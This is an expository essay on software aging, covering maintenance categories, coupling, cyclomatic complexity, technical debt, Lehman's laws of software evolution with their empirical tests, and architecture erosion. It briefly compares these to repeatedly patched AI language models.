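# Software aging, growing complexity and technical debt, and whether patched AI systems share them

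## Maintenance, complexity and debt: the basic ideas

Software aging is the decline of a computer program over the years in which people use and change it. In *Software Aging*, Parnas (1994) accepted that a correct program stays correct, as a theorem does, but thought this irrelevant. He wrote that the first product he built, in 1960, would still do its job if he could find a Bendix computer to run it on, but that nobody would want to use it because people now expected menus and instant responses. As the world around a program changes, its owners have to change the program too, and those changes can also do harm.

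Programmers have been trying to explain that harm for about fifty years. Their explanations may also apply to AI models, because the companies that release these models keep correcting them, often one fault at a time.

### What happens after release

Programmers call the work on a released program maintenance. The *SWEBOK Guide V4.0*, a 2024 handbook of software engineering, defines maintenance as everything people do to support software in operation at reasonable cost, and follows an international standard in sorting the changes into five types. If the program behind an online shop charges the wrong postage and a programmer fixes it, that is corrective maintenance. If the programmer finds the fault before any customer does, the fix is preventive. Adaptive maintenance keeps the program usable when its surroundings change, such as the operating system. Additive maintenance adds a new feature,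 such as gift wrapping, and perfective maintenance makes smaller improvements to speed, documentation or the code itself. The standard groups the first two types as corrections and the other three as enhancements.

The handbook puts enhancing and adapting software at over 80% of maintenance, which would leave less than a fifth for fixing faults. A much-quoted survey from 1978 gives nearly the same split, with 17.4% of effort going to corrections. Schach, Jin and colleagues (2003), in *Determining the Distribution of Maintenance Categories*, found that the survey rested on estimates by 69 maintenance managers, fewer than half of whom said they had reasonably accurate data. They then examined actual changes to three products: a commercial real-time program, the core of the Linux operating system, and the GCC compilers, which translate source code into a form a machine can run. Corrections made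 up 53.4% of the changes when they counted by module and 56.7% when they counted change log entries.

The 1978 managers estimated effort, while Schach and colleagues counted changes. In earlier work that Schach and colleagues cite, a correction took about 1.8 times the effort of a perfective change of similar size, so converting their counts into effort would probably widen the gap between the two results. Schach and colleagues' sample is a bigger concern. The managers mostly ran business data processing, and a compiler or an operating system may need a different mix of work. Schach and colleagues answer that one of their three products was commercial, but that product was a real-time program of 12,000 lines, which is not much closer to a payroll system than a compiler is. The handbook's 80% is less certain than its wording suggests, and the 50% isn't a reliable figure for all software either.

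### Modules and coupling

To repair a program or add a feature, a programmer has to find the right place in the code and change it without breaking anything else. Dividing the program into modules makes this easier. *Structured design* (Stevens, Myers and Constantine, 1974) defines a module as one or more consecutive program statements with a name by which the rest of the program can call them. Ideally, a programmer can use or repair one module without knowing much about the others.

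Coupling is how much one module depends on the details of another. Stevens and colleagues illustrate it with a module called GETCOMM, which fetches the next command from a terminal. GETCOMM calls a second module, READT, to read a line of text, and READT gets the terminal's address from a variable that belongs to GETCOMM. Suppose a programmer later adds GETDATA, which uses READT to fetch data from a different terminal. GETDATA has to overwrite the variable in GETCOMM, so the next time GETCOMM runs, it reads from the wrong terminal, even though its own code has not changed. If READT took the address as an input instead, adding GETDATA would not break GETCOMM.

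Stevens and colleagues used the term "ripple" effects for errors that spread when a change in one part causes an error in another, which needs a further change, and so on. By their formula, M modules that all share N variables have N × M × (M − 1) paths along which a change in one module could disturb another. Three modules sharing 25 variables have 150 such paths, and a fourth module doubles the number to 300. These figures are upper limits, since most modules will use only a few of the variables, but a programmer who does not know which ones has to consider them all.

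### Counting the paths through a piece of code

Coupling concerns the connections between modules, while cyclomatic complexity counts the branching inside one. In *A Complexity Measure*, McCabe (1976) wanted a way to spot modules that would be hard to test or maintain, and he thought length was a poor guide. A 50-line program made up of 25 yes-or-no tests in a row has about 33.5 million (2 to the power 25) possible routes through it, and no one will test more than a few.

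Counting every route is impractical because a single loop can make the number infinite. McCabe instead counted independent routes, a basic set that can be combined to form all the others. If one draws a module as a diagram, with *n* blocks of code joined by *e* arrows, the number of independent routes is *e* − *n* + 2. This equals the number of conditions in the code plus one, so one can find it without drawing the diagram. The 25 tests in a row score 26.

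Here is a short function, invented for illustration, that works out the postage for a parcel:

```
def postage(weight, country):
    if weight > 20:
        fee = 15
    else:
        fee = 5
    if country != "home":
        fee = fee + 10
    return fee
```

It has two conditions, one on weight and one on country, so its cyclomatic complexity is 3. (The diagram has six blocks and seven arrows, and 7 − 6 + 2 is also 3.) Now the sales department signs a contract with a large customer, Acme, which promises free delivery within the home country. The quickest way to honour it is to patch the special case in:

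```
def postage(weight, country, customer):
    if weight > 20:
        fee = 15
    else:
        fee = 5
    if country != "home":
        fee = fee + 10
    if customer == "Acme" and country == "home":
        fee = 0
    return fee
```

The patch's two extra lines raise the complexity from 3 to 5. They add only one "if", but McCabe counted each condition in a compound test separately, because "A and B" is a shorter way of writing one test inside another. Coupling has also increased, because every part of the shop's software that calls the postage code must now supply the customer's name, and the postage code now contains a fact about a sales contract. If Acme changes its name, someone has to know to check the postage code.

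McCabe advised programmers to split or rewrite any module that scored above 10, a limit he called "reasonable, but not magical". He made an exception for long lists of separate cases. As evidence, he described 24 subroutines from a graphics system, with scores as high as 64. Their ranking by complexity closely matched the project members' ranking by reliability. But the members had picked those subroutines because they were troublesome, so this is a rather weak test.

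Shepperd (1988) reviewed the published studies in *A critique of cyclomatic complexity as a software metric* and concluded that for a large class of software, cyclomatic complexity is no more than a stand-in for the number of lines, which often predicted errors and effort better. He also pointed out that a program's total score rises by one whenever a programmer moves some code into a new subroutine, unless the move removes duplication, even though shorter subroutines are usually easier to read. The postage function is consistent with his point about length, since it grew from eight lines to ten while its score rose by two. Cyclomatic complexity remains useful as a quick, exact count of branching, but it is weak evidence about how hard people will find the code to understand.

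### Debt, principal and interest

Instead of the Acme patch, a programmer could have built a table of customer contracts for the postage code to consult, which would have taken longer that week but made the next contract easier. The quick option is usually called technical debt, a comparison that comes from Ward Cunningham, a programmer at Wyatt Software. In *The WyCash Portfolio Management System*, Cunningham (1992) described a program for managers of short-term investments such as those that pension funds hold. New kinds of securities kept appearing, and customers valued fast changes at least as much as the product's fit to their present needs, so his small team grew the program from a working prototype and rewrote its mature sections many times.

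"Shipping first time code is like going into debt," Cunningham wrote. Releasing the early version is like taking out a loan, and rewriting it later repays the loan. Until then, every minute that programmers spend on the "not-quite-right code" counts as interest. Cunningham thought a little of this debt was worth taking on because it speeds development, provided that the rewrite comes promptly. He compared the traditional alternative, working out the whole program in detail before writing any of it, to paying in full up front. He feared debt that was never repaid, and warned that enough unconsolidated code could bring an entire engineering organisation to a standstill.

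Cunningham later felt that people had misread him. In a 2009 video, transcribed by Kim and Wang in *Ward Explains Debt Metaphor*, he said he had invented the metaphor to explain to his boss why the team kept reworking a program that already ran. The team had learned more about financial objects since writing the code, and would keep stumbling wherever the code disagreed with what they now knew. In this account, the debt is the gap between a program and its programmers' current understanding. He said he was never in favour of writing code poorly, and that borrowing only works if the first version is clean enough to rework.

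Most people now use the term more loosely, for any software shortcut that saves effort today but requires extra effort later. In *An Analysis of Technical Debt Management Through Resources Allocation Policies in Software Maintenance Process*, Franco, dos Santos and colleagues (2016) complain that the term now covers almost any obstacle in building or selling software, and cite a review that sorted technical debt into ten categories, from requirements to documentation. The loose sense still includes two useful quantities. The principal is the effort needed to repair the shortcut now, and the interest is the extra work it causes until someone repairs it.

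Suppose, with invented numbers, that replacing the Acme patch and a few others like it with a proper table would take 16 hours, which is the principal. The patches add half an hour of work each time somebody changes the postage code, which happens four times a year. The interest is then two hours a year, and the repair needs eight years to save the 16 hours spent on it. If the shop starts signing a new contract every week, and each one requires a change to the postage code, the repair saves that time in under eight months. If nobody changes the postage code again, the interest is zero.

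Fowler warns in *Technical Debt* that the comparison with a bank loan also misleads people about timing. He thinks a team that neglects its design to go faster loses the advantage within weeks, while most people would guess months. He also separates deliberate debts from inadvertent ones, and prudent debts from reckless ones. No one can observe the interest directly. Franco and colleagues treat it as the difference between what maintenance costs and what it would have cost without the shortcuts, and the second figure is always an estimate.

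### Two meanings of "software aging"

The phrase "software aging" has two largely unrelated meanings. Parnas used it to describe programs that lose value over the years, either because their owners fail to update them or because people who do not understand their design change them badly. This kind can be called design aging. The problem is in the source code, so restarting the computer does not fix it.

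Other researchers use "software aging" for something that happens while a program runs. A server might, because of a programming mistake, set aside a kilobyte of memory for each request and never release it. After a million requests it has lost about a gigabyte. It slows down and may eventually crash, though its code has not changed. This is called runtime aging, and a restart clears it until the memory fills up again. Engineers sometimes schedule restarts before trouble begins, a practice called rejuvenation.

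Parnas anticipated the confusion and discussed the memory problem in a short section of his paper headed "Kidney failure". He considered it distinct from aging and easier to cure, since a cleaning process, which he compared to dialysis, can recover the lost space. But he noted that a careless change to old code can introduce a leak.

### How developers build and correct a language model

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. The ordinary code that runs it is fairly short. Models answer differently from one another almost entirely because of their weights, which are billions of numbers that the code combines with the input. No programmer writes the weights. In the first and most general stage of training, called pretraining, the developer feeds the model an enormous quantity of text while an automatic procedure repeatedly adjusts the weights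 to improve the predictions. In post-training, the developer trains the model further on example conversations, graded answers and practice tasks. This stage shapes the model's behavior, including whether it follows instructions, what tone it takes and which requests it refuses.

Two other layers lie outside the weights. The system prompt is text that the developer, or a business using the model, places before the user's messages, and anyone with access can edit it in minutes. Many developers also run separate filters, often smaller models, that check users' messages and the main model's replies and can block either.

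A developer who learns that a released model gives bad advice about combining two medicines can try to correct it in several ways. They can write training examples about those medicines and run more post-training (examples added to remove one particular fault are called corrective data). They can also add a sentence to the system prompt, or set a filter to catch answers that mention both drugs. Each of these fixes looks much like the Acme patch, a special case that someone adds under time pressure to a system that mostly works.

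The resemblance could easily mislead. Weights have no lines or named modules, so they contain no conditions to count and no obvious boundaries across which to measure coupling. A developer can also discard the weights and train a new model from scratch, though the new model may inherit the old training data, prompt and filters. The comparison is also only worth making if ordinary programs get worse under repeated change, which programmers believed well before anyone had measured much. It is therefore an open question whether maintained software decays, and by which mechanisms, and whether AI models decay in the same way when their developers repeatedly correct them.

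## The laws of software evolution and their tests

Attempts to measure whether programs get worse as people change them go back to 1969, when Meir Lehman studied how programmers at IBM worked. IBM kept his report confidential and did little with it (Herraiz, Rodriguez and colleagues, *The Evolution of the Laws of Software Evolution*, 2013). Lehman and his colleague Laszlo Belady later analysed the release records of OS/360, the operating system for IBM's large computers, and Lehman turned the patterns into what he called the laws of software evolution. One of them is that a program grows more complex as people change it, unless they work to prevent that.

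### The OS/360 records

In *A model of large program development*, Belady and Lehman (1976) analysed 21 releases of OS/360, leaving out two early ones that they thought unrepresentative. For each release they knew the date, the size of the system in modules, and how many modules the programmers had "handled" while preparing it. The figures varied a lot from one release to the next, but the averages were smooth. The system grew by about 200 modules per release, but the releases came further and further apart, so its growth per day slowed. Programmers handled about eleven modules a day throughout, even though IBM changed its methods, tools and staffing.

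The system grew by more than about 400 modules in each of three releases, and all three went badly. One was so poor that IBM had to follow it with an unplanned clean-up release. The other two were late and had disappointing performance, and after the last of them the system split into at least two.

Belady and Lehman had no direct measure of complexity, so they used the share of the system's modules that programmers handled in each release. Their fitted curve rises from about 14% to roughly two-thirds by the 21st release. Spreading ripple effects could produce this rise, but programmers also handle more modules when they have more work to do. Since OS/360 kept growing by about the same amount per release, extra features are not the obvious explanation, though extra repairs or support for new hardware could be. Belady and Lehman called the measure "clearly inadequate" and used it because they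 had the data.

They also noticed that the share rose when the work went faster. They attributed this to hurried teams making more errors and tending to remove the symptoms of a fault instead of finding its cause. Some people who had worked on the system agreed.

### The eight laws

Lehman announced three laws in a 1974 lecture at Imperial College London. He had five by 1978 and eight by 1996, and he reworded several along the way. In their 1996 form, they say roughly the following:

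| Law | Claim | First stated |
|---|---|---|
| I. Continuing change | People must keep adapting a program, or it becomes less and less satisfactory to use | 1974 |
| II. Increasing complexity | Changing a program makes it more complex and harder to change, unless people work to prevent this | 1974 |
| III. Self-regulation | Feedback regulates the way a program evolves | 1974 |
| IV. Conservation of organisational stability | An organisation's rate of work on a program tends to stay constant | 1978 |
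| V. Conservation of familiarity | The need to stay familiar with a program limits how fast it can grow | 1978 |
| VI. Continuing growth | People must keep adding functions to keep users satisfied | 1996 |
| VII. Declining quality | A program's quality will seem to decline unless people rigorously adapt it to its surroundings | 1996 |
| VIII. Feedback system | Evolution is a feedback process with many levels, loops and participants | 1996 |

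Lehman first stated the law of increasing complexity in terms of entropy. In 1974 he wrote that a system's entropy grows over time unless people do "specific work" to hold it steady or bring it down. Entropy is a measure of disorder in physics, and he chose the word to stress that changes degrade a program's structure. Belady and Lehman still used it in 1976, explaining it as "unstructuredness". In 1978 Lehman replaced it with "complexity", the usual term among researchers: "As a large program is continuously changed, its complexity, which reflects deteriorating structure, increases". He kept the exception, "unless work is done to maintain or reduce it."

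### Programs that the laws cover

The 1978 law applied only to large programs, by which Lehman meant those built by teams with several levels of management. He found no clear line between large and small, and programs of similar size could behave differently. In 1980 he replaced the size condition with a classification of programs into three types.

An S-type program has a fixed specification, and one can prove whether the program meets it. A routine that sorts a list of numbers is an example, and it is finished once it is correct. A P-type program deals with a problem that people can state exactly but cannot solve exactly in practice, so it has to approximate. Chess is a standard example, since the rules never change but programmers keep finding better ways to choose a move. An E-type program serves a real-world activity, as the online shop with the Acme contract does. It has to change as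 the world changes, and its use also changes what people want from it. Customers who can order online, for example, soon want to track their parcels there too. Lehman's laws describe only E-type programs.

The types can be hard to tell apart. In *Studying the laws of software evolution in a long-lived FLOSS project*, Gonzalez-Barahona, Robles and colleagues (2013) examined glibc, a library of basic routines that most Linux systems use. It implements published standards, which would suggest P-type, but they classed it as E-type because the standards and the supported hardware changed so much. They also noted that the Linux developers were unhappy enough with its direction in 1992 to maintain their own version for several years.

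### The cost of complexity and the price of holding it steady

Textbooks credit Belady and Lehman with a formula for the effort of maintaining a program:

M = P + K·e^(c − d)

M is the total effort, and P is the productive part, such as working out a change and coding it. The rest is effort spent understanding the program. K is a constant that an organisation estimates from its own records, and *e* is about 2.718. The complexity that comes from poor structure and documentation is *c*, and *d* is how familiar the programmers are with the program.

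Suppose, using invented numbers, that a job needs 100 hours of productive work and K is 10 hours. If *c* is 3 and *d* is 2, understanding the program takes 10 × 2.718, or about 27 hours, and the total is 127. If experienced programmers leave and *d* drops to 1, the same job takes 174 hours. If the structure then deteriorates until *c* is 4, it takes 301 hours.

There is no agreed scale for *c* or *d*, so the formula is better read as a claim that lost structure and lost familiarity compound each other than as a way to predict hours. Belady and Lehman's 1976 paper has a similar expression, in which complexity doubles repeatedly while documentation, accessibility and learning halve it again. They described that expression as qualitative.

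Belady and Lehman divided a fixed budget into three kinds of work: "progressive" work, which adds features and repairs faults; "antiregressive" work, such as documentation and restructuring, which reduces the effort needed to understand the software; and the extra work that accumulated complexity causes. Woodside built on the same distinction in a 1980 model, which Herraiz and colleagues describe as the first mathematical model of software evolution.

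A simplified version, offered here only as an illustration, shows how the balance works. Suppose each day of feature work adds *a* units of complexity and each day of clean-up removes *b* units. If a team spends a share *s* of its time on clean-up, it adds (1 − *s*) × *a* units per day and removes *s* × *b*. The two are equal when

s = a / (a + b)

If a day of feature work makes a program one unit worse and a day of clean-up makes it four units better, the team needs to spend one day in five on clean-up to keep the program from getting worse. If the team spends only one day in ten, then every ten days it adds nine units and removes four, and the program gets five units worse.

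The illustration assumes that *a* and *b* stay the same. If feature work does more damage in a program that is already tangled, *a* rises, and a team that waits until *a* has doubled needs to spend a third of its time on clean-up just to keep complexity from growing. Belady and Lehman simulated managers who neglect clean-up until progress visibly slows, then order more of it, then relax once things improve. The simulated program's growth rises and falls in cycles, as OS/360's did, while its complexity slowly increases over the long run.

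### Tests that measured growth

If complexity keeps rising and the rate of work stays constant, a program should grow more and more slowly. Size is easy to count, so many researchers tested the laws by plotting it over time.

The early results depended on who wrote the program. Herraiz and colleagues describe a 1988 doctoral thesis by Pirzada, who compared versions of the Unix operating system from three settings. The commercial versions slowed down as Lehman predicted. The versions from Bell Labs researchers and from the University of California at Berkeley kept growing rapidly, and Berkeley's growth accelerated. Pirzada blamed commercial pressure for the decay. Lehman's own project in the 1990s, called FEAST, found support for seven of the eight laws in industry data and computer simulations. It lacked data on the remaining law, increasing complexity.

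Open-source projects, whose code anyone can inspect, gave researchers much more code to study. Godfrey and Tu studied 96 releases of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, from 1994 to 2000. The kernel grew from about 200,000 lines to more than two million, roughly in proportion to the square of its age. Lehman called Linux an anomaly and objected to the measurements, because he had counted modules per release while Godfrey and Tu counted lines of code by date.

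The time scale can matter, because OS/360 itself grew steadily per release but ever more slowly per day. The size measure seems to matter less. Herraiz and colleagues cite comparisons of thousands of programs in which counting lines and counting modules gave similar results. In 2005 Robles and colleagues extended the analysis to 19 projects and reported, as Godfrey and Tu had, that the growth contradicted four of the laws, including the law of increasing complexity.

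Koch fitted growth curves to 8,621 projects on SourceForge, a website that hosts open-source software. According to Herraiz and colleagues, most grew at a steady or falling rate, as the laws predict, while the growth of about 40% sped up. The majority is weak support for the laws, because 67.5% of the projects had a single developer and many projects on SourceForge are hobbies that their owners have abandoned. An abandoned program stops growing, so it fits the prediction even though it isn't the kind of program that the laws describe. The projects whose growth sped up were mostly large ones with many participants, which are much closer to what Lehman had in mind.

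Israeli and Feitelson re-examined Linux in 2010 and found that its growth had stopped accelerating. Until version 2.5, Linux's developers had added new features in one branch of the code and only fixed faults in the other. Afterwards they did both in one branch, and growth became linear. When Israeli and Feitelson looked at the parts of the kernel separately, they found that the earlier acceleration also consisted of stretches of linear growth. They concluded that Linux followed most of the laws, although Godfrey and Tu had found that it broke four of the first five.

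Growth is a weak proxy for complexity because it depends on how many people are working. A tangled program can still grow quickly if it attracts new programmers fast enough, as plausibly happened with Linux and Koch's large projects. By contrast, the glibc library never had more than eight people committing changes in a month, and it grew in a straight line from 1995 to 2005, by about 7,500 lines a month. Gonzalez-Barahona and colleagues thought the small team explained the steady pace. In none of these projects does growth measure how hard a given change was to make.

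### Tests that measured complexity

Israeli and Feitelson also found that the average cyclomatic complexity of Linux's functions was falling because developers kept adding small, simple functions. The old, complex functions may not have become any simpler.

An edit can raise total complexity while lowering the average. If a programmer splits a function that scores 5 into two smaller ones without removing any duplication, the total rises to 6, as Shepperd's criticism of the measure implies, and the average falls to 3. Researchers would count this edit as evidence for the law of increasing complexity if they used totals, and against it if they used averages.

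In *Towards a better understanding of software evolution*, Neamtiu, Xie and Chen (2011) tested all eight laws on nine open-source C programs, including the Samba file server and the Sendmail mail server. They covered 705 releases and a combined 108 years of development. To test the law of increasing complexity, they fitted a straight line to each of five measures and accepted the law if the line rose and the rise was unlikely to be chance.

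| Measure | Programs in which it rose, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Total cyclomatic complexity | 9 |
| Total coupling through shared variables | 9 |
| Average number of calls per function | 2 |
| Cyclomatic complexity divided by the number of possible module pairs | 3 |
| Coupling divided by the number of possible module pairs | 1 |

The totals rose because the programs grew. The last two rows are meant to correct for size by dividing by the number of possible pairs of modules, but this overcorrects, at least for cyclomatic complexity. Samba went from 2 modules to 479 over the period, so its possible pairs went from 1 to 114,481, while its code grew about 190-fold. Its complexity per pair could have risen only if its total cyclomatic complexity had grown more than 114,481-fold. Dividing by pairs makes more sense for coupling, which is a relation between modules, though a large program in which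 every module depended on every other would be unusable.

In *Studying Software Evolution for Taming Software Complexity*, Suh and Neamtiu had applied a gentler correction to seven of the same programs, dividing cyclomatic complexity by lines of code. Complexity per line rose in six of them. Four of those six (Samba, Sendmail, BIND and Vsftpd) fail the test that divides by module pairs instead. The programs and most of the releases are the same, so the difference in results comes almost entirely from the divisor. Complexity per line seems the better measure of how dense the branching is, and it supports Lehman's law.

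Other measures of complexity give different results. *Research trends in structural software complexity* (Mens, 2016) describes a study by Darcy and colleagues of 108 small open-source projects. Their score combined coupling with a lack of cohesion, which is how poorly the parts of a module belong together. Complexity rose in 38 projects, fell in 17 and stayed the same in 53. Most of those 53 were not growing, so they are a poor test of how growth affects complexity. Of the 17 that became simpler, 11 were growing, which is harder to reconcile with Lehman's laws. Mens also cites the Mozilla web browser, whose coupling fell after a redesign and stayed low as it grew.

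A more recent test returned to entropy, Lehman's original word. In *Information-Theoretic Detection of Unusual Source Code Changes*, Torres, Baltes and colleagues (2025) measured the entropy of 95 open-source Java projects across 294,028 commits, or recorded batches of changes. They used the term as in information theory, where it measures how unpredictable the next item in a sequence is. Code has higher entropy when it mixes many different words in similar proportions than when it repeats a few.

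Total entropy trended upwards in nearly every project. Entropy per file is more informative, because the total goes up whenever someone adds a file. It rose early and then levelled off in 73 projects, kept rising in 21, and stayed flat in one. Torres and colleagues concluded that their data mostly agreed with the law, since the levelling off usually came only after a third to a half of a project's history and seemed to need deliberate effort. One could equally say that three-quarters of the projects got the problem under control. Entropy also had little to do with branching, since its correlation with cyclomatic complexity averaged only 0.13 for individual files. So although they used Lehman's word, it isn't clear that they measured what he meant by it.

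### Why the law of increasing complexity is hard to refute

A 2013 review by Herraiz and colleagues listed nine sets of results on open-source software. The laws of continuing change and continuing growth held in all nine. The law of increasing complexity failed at least partly in eight, and the exception was a study that assessed eight projects by judgement rather than measurement. The reviewers concluded that open-source programs do not become harder to change as they evolve.

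That conclusion goes further than the evidence does. Five of the eight unfavourable results measured only size, so they show that the programs kept growing, which a larger team could explain. Another comes from Neamtiu and colleagues, who were more cautious. They found that the answer depended on the measure and asked for a more precise definition. The support for continuing change is also weaker than it looks, because Neamtiu and colleagues chose programs that people were actively maintaining, and Torres and colleagues required a commit within the past month. Programs selected this way are bound to show change. A proper test would also need programs that people had stopped changing, to see whether their users grew dissatisfied.

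Herraiz and colleagues found no instructions for measuring complexity in Lehman's laws or his other publications, so each researcher has to choose a measure. Summaries of old studies also conflict. Herraiz and colleagues say a 1982 study by Lawrence supported both continuing change and increasing complexity, but Neamtiu and colleagues say it found little evidence for any law except continuing change.

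A deeper problem is that the exception for clean-up makes the law hard to refute, because if complexity does not rise, somebody may have cleaned up the code. In glibc, the median file grew until about 1998 and then stayed the same size for over a decade, while programmers went on changing the code. The average file kept growing until about 2005, because a few large files got larger. Gonzalez-Barahona and colleagues, who used file size as their measure of complexity, asked whether the law had stopped holding or whether the programmers had been cleaning up. They could not tell without going through the commits one by one.

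In the clean-up balance, the law claims only that *a* is above zero, meaning that ordinary feature work adds complexity. A program's complexity can hold steady at any value of *a* if clean-up matches it, so a researcher testing the claim would have to separate clean-up from other changes and measure the effect of each. Suh and Neamtiu began to do this by finding the releases in which complexity fell and reading what the programmers had changed. They attributed some of the reductions to deliberate steps, such as moving repeated code into its own functions. Neamtiu and colleagues later concluded from the same work that programmers rarely set out to reduce complexity, and that it usually falls as a by-product of a large redesign. If that is right, unnoticed clean-up is a weak explanation for programs that stay simple, and those programs count more strongly against the law than its exception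 for clean-up suggests.

A better test would also measure how much effort a change of a given size takes as a program gets older, rather than measuring the code. Lehman's law is about this effort, and it is what maintainers care about. Open-source projects seldom record the hours people work, but the company behind one large telephone switch recorded its programmers' effort.

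## How uninformed changes wear down a design

Lehman's second law doesn't explain how changes make a program harder to change. Parnas proposed a mechanism in 1994, arguing from experience rather than measurements. It involves both of his causes of design aging, which he thought could together quickly destroy a product's value.

David Parnas called owners' failure to update a program "lack of movement". Users leave such a program once a newer product is worth the retraining. He called changes by people who do not understand the design "ignorant surgery".

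Uninformed changes and late features make each other more likely. Programmers who do not understand the old code find it easiest to add new code beside it, so the program grows, sometimes to ten or a hundred times its size within several years. Every change then takes longer, because programmers have more code to search and more places to alter. New features arrive late and customers leave. Parnas expected that hiring more programmers to catch up would add cost and delay, driving away still more customers. The new programmers also know the design least, so they are the most likely to damage it.

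### From one exception to a program nobody understands

Suppose the online shop's software has three layers. The screens are the pages that customers see, the rules layer makes decisions such as how much postage to charge, and the storage layer keeps the records. The designer lets each layer call only the layer directly below it. That way the shop decides in one place which orders a customer should see, so the screens are consistent.

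The shop asks a new programmer to show each customer's recent orders on the home page. The programmer does not know the rule, which is not written anywhere in the code. They find a storage function that returns a customer's orders and call it directly from the home page. The page works, and the testers find no problems.

A year later, the shop starts letting customers cancel orders. A second programmer, who does know the design, changes the rules layer to leave out cancelled orders. That should be enough under the design, but the home page still shows them, and customers complain. With a release due, the second programmer adds a check for cancelled orders to the home page as well.

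The code that selects which orders to show is now in two places: the rules layer, where the design puts it, and the home page, which is an exception. When the shop begins accepting returns, a third programmer has to know about both. If they know only about the rules layer, returned orders will disappear from every page except the home page.

After thirty changes like this, the original designer can no longer predict what a change will affect, because the rule now has thirty exceptions that the designer has never seen. The programmers who made the exceptions know their own but may never have learned the rule. Parnas concluded that nobody understands the product by this stage. The documentation is little help, since maintainers in a hurry tend not to update it.

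The second programmer knew the design and still made it worse, so ignorance is not the only cause of the damage. The harm also took a year to appear. *Understanding software architecture erosion* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2021), a review of 73 studies, calls such a delay an "incubation period", during which a program can perform well although its structure has already deteriorated.

### Erosion and drift

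The usual names for this kind of damage come from *Foundations for the Study of Software Architecture* (Perry and Wolf, 1992). Perry and Wolf defined a program's architecture as its main elements, the constraints on how those elements fit together, and the reasons for the constraints. They called the result of violating the architecture "architectural erosion", and compared such violations to removing load-bearing walls from a building. The home page's direct call to storage is one such violation.

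Architectural drift comes from insensitivity to the architecture. Suppose each programmer who adds a screen to the shop invents a new way of fetching and displaying prices. Even if every screen still goes through the rules layer, as the design requires, a newcomer reading the code will find it harder to see that requirement. Perry and Wolf thought drift made programs hard to adapt rather than causing disasters, but that it also obscured the architecture and so made violations much easier. They wanted architects to state which constraints were load-bearing and which were decoration, so that programmers would know which ones they could safely ignore.

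Later researchers have used the term "erosion" more loosely. In Li and colleagues' review, 30 studies defined it as violation of the intended design, nine as a deteriorating structure, six as falling quality and three as a loss of the ability to change. Li and colleagues measure erosion against the design the team currently wants, not the one it first wrote down. By that measure, the shop's programmers could end the violation by deciding that screens may read orders directly, but they would still have two copies of the check for cancelled orders.

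### Comparing the intended design with the code

If someone has written down the intended dependencies, a tool can compare them with the calls between modules in the source code. Li and colleagues mention two kinds of violation. A divergence is a dependency that the design does not allow, and an absence is one that the design requires but the code lacks. For example, if the shop's design also requires the rules layer to record refunds in an audit log, and a programmer removes that call to make refunds faster, the code has an absence.

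| Dependency | In the intended design | In the code | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screens call rules | Yes | Yes | Match |
| Rules call storage | Yes | Yes | Match |
| Screens call storage | No | Yes | Divergence |
| Rules call audit log | Yes | No | Absence |

The comparison shows the home page's shortcut but not the second copy of the check for cancelled orders, because copying a decision creates no call between modules. The program's history might reveal the copy. Mens describes a method that treats modules as coupled if programmers tend to change them together, even if neither refers to the other. After a few policy changes, this method would identify the home page and the rules layer as coupled.

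Researchers seldom use history in this way. *Architectural Degradation* (Ahmad, Su and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 284 studies and found that 56.7% analysed the code's structure, 27.1% checked it against rules or looked for known bad patterns, and only 12.0% examined how it had changed over time. Language models extracted these data, and human checkers judged 73% to 89% of the sampled extractions correct, depending on the question and the model. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but the gap between 57% and 12% is too wide for these errors to matter much.

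### Evidence from a telephone switch

*Does Code Decay?* (Eick, Graves and colleagues, 2001), the best-known study of a program's history, examined the telephone switch whose developers' hours were on record. The system was about fifteen years old and had roughly 100 million lines of source code, and more than 10,000 developers had worked on it. The developers almost unanimously believed that the code was getting worse. Eick and colleagues called code decayed if it was "more difficult to change than it should be", judged by the cost of a change, the time it took and the quality of the result.

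The study covered one subsystem, with about 100 modules, 2,500 files and 27,000 change requests. In a well-divided program, most changes stay within one file. The chance that a change request touched more than one file fell to under 2% in 1989, after initial development ended, then rose to more than 5% by 1996.

The trend is clear, though about 95% of requests still touched a single file at the end. Eick and colleagues acknowledged that the subsystem's growth could explain part of it. A reorganisation could explain some more, because the company had moved from giving each module an owner to giving each feature an owner, who made changes wherever the feature needed them. Three module owners might have filed three requests for work that one feature owner would file as a single request touching three files.

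Eick and colleagues also drew maps of the subsystem, placing modules close together if programmers had often changed them in the same request. At the end of 1988 the map had two distinct clusters, one of 11 modules and one of 26. The distance between the clusters, divided by a measure of how spread out they were, fell from 6.43 to 3.77 a year later and to 3.56 by 1996, when the clusters were no longer visible. Eick and colleagues suspected that unanticipated features had helped destroy the separation. But more than nine-tenths of the fall came during 1989, when requests that touched several files were at their rarest, so the merging of the clusters and the later rise in such requests may have had different causes.

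The fault records came from a companion paper, *Predicting Fault Incidence Using Software Change History* (1998). A module's past changes predicted its future faults better than its size did, and recent changes mattered most. In the best model, a change's contribution to the predicted faults is multiplied by e^(−0.75), or about 0.47, every year. Measures of complexity added nothing to predictions that already used the size and dates of the changes.

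The number of developers who had worked on a module also made no difference to its faults. If ignorant surgery were the main cause of faults, one might expect modules that many people had changed to have more of them. Eick and colleagues suggested that strict programming standards could have hidden the effect. The number of developers is also a poor measure of how well they understand a design.

Hours were recorded only for whole features, such as call waiting, and Eick and colleagues had data for 54 of them. Features that touched more files took more hours, even after allowing for the number of lines added and deleted. By their formula, touching 20 files instead of 10 raises the effort by about 58%, other things being equal, while touching two instead of one raises it by about 10%. The formula explained 38% of the variation. It also implied that features with more separate edits took less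 effort. Eick and colleagues found this puzzling and traced it to about five unusual features.

A more basic limitation is that the formula does not include the date. Eick and colleagues found that changes to more files took more effort and that changes touched more files over time, but they did not measure whether the same change took longer in 1996 than in 1989. They called the evidence for decay mixed but persuasive on the whole, and saw no sign of "dramatic, widespread decay". The product was still successful and gaining features, and they had only anecdotes about systems that nobody could change any more.

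In one of their examples of a violated design, the original designers had assumed that a subscriber's telephone stays in one place, and then customers started carrying wireless phones from one area to another. Even a programmer who fully understood the design would have had to break that assumption.

### Mozilla before and after its redesign

A team can also reverse the damage. In *Exploring the Structure of Complex Software Designs* (2006), MacCormack and colleagues compared Linux with the Mozilla web browser, which began as a commercial product. They used a grid to mark which files in each program depended on which others. The first version of Mozilla was less modular than Linux. Its developers then redesigned it to make it more modular, and the new version was more modular than Linux.

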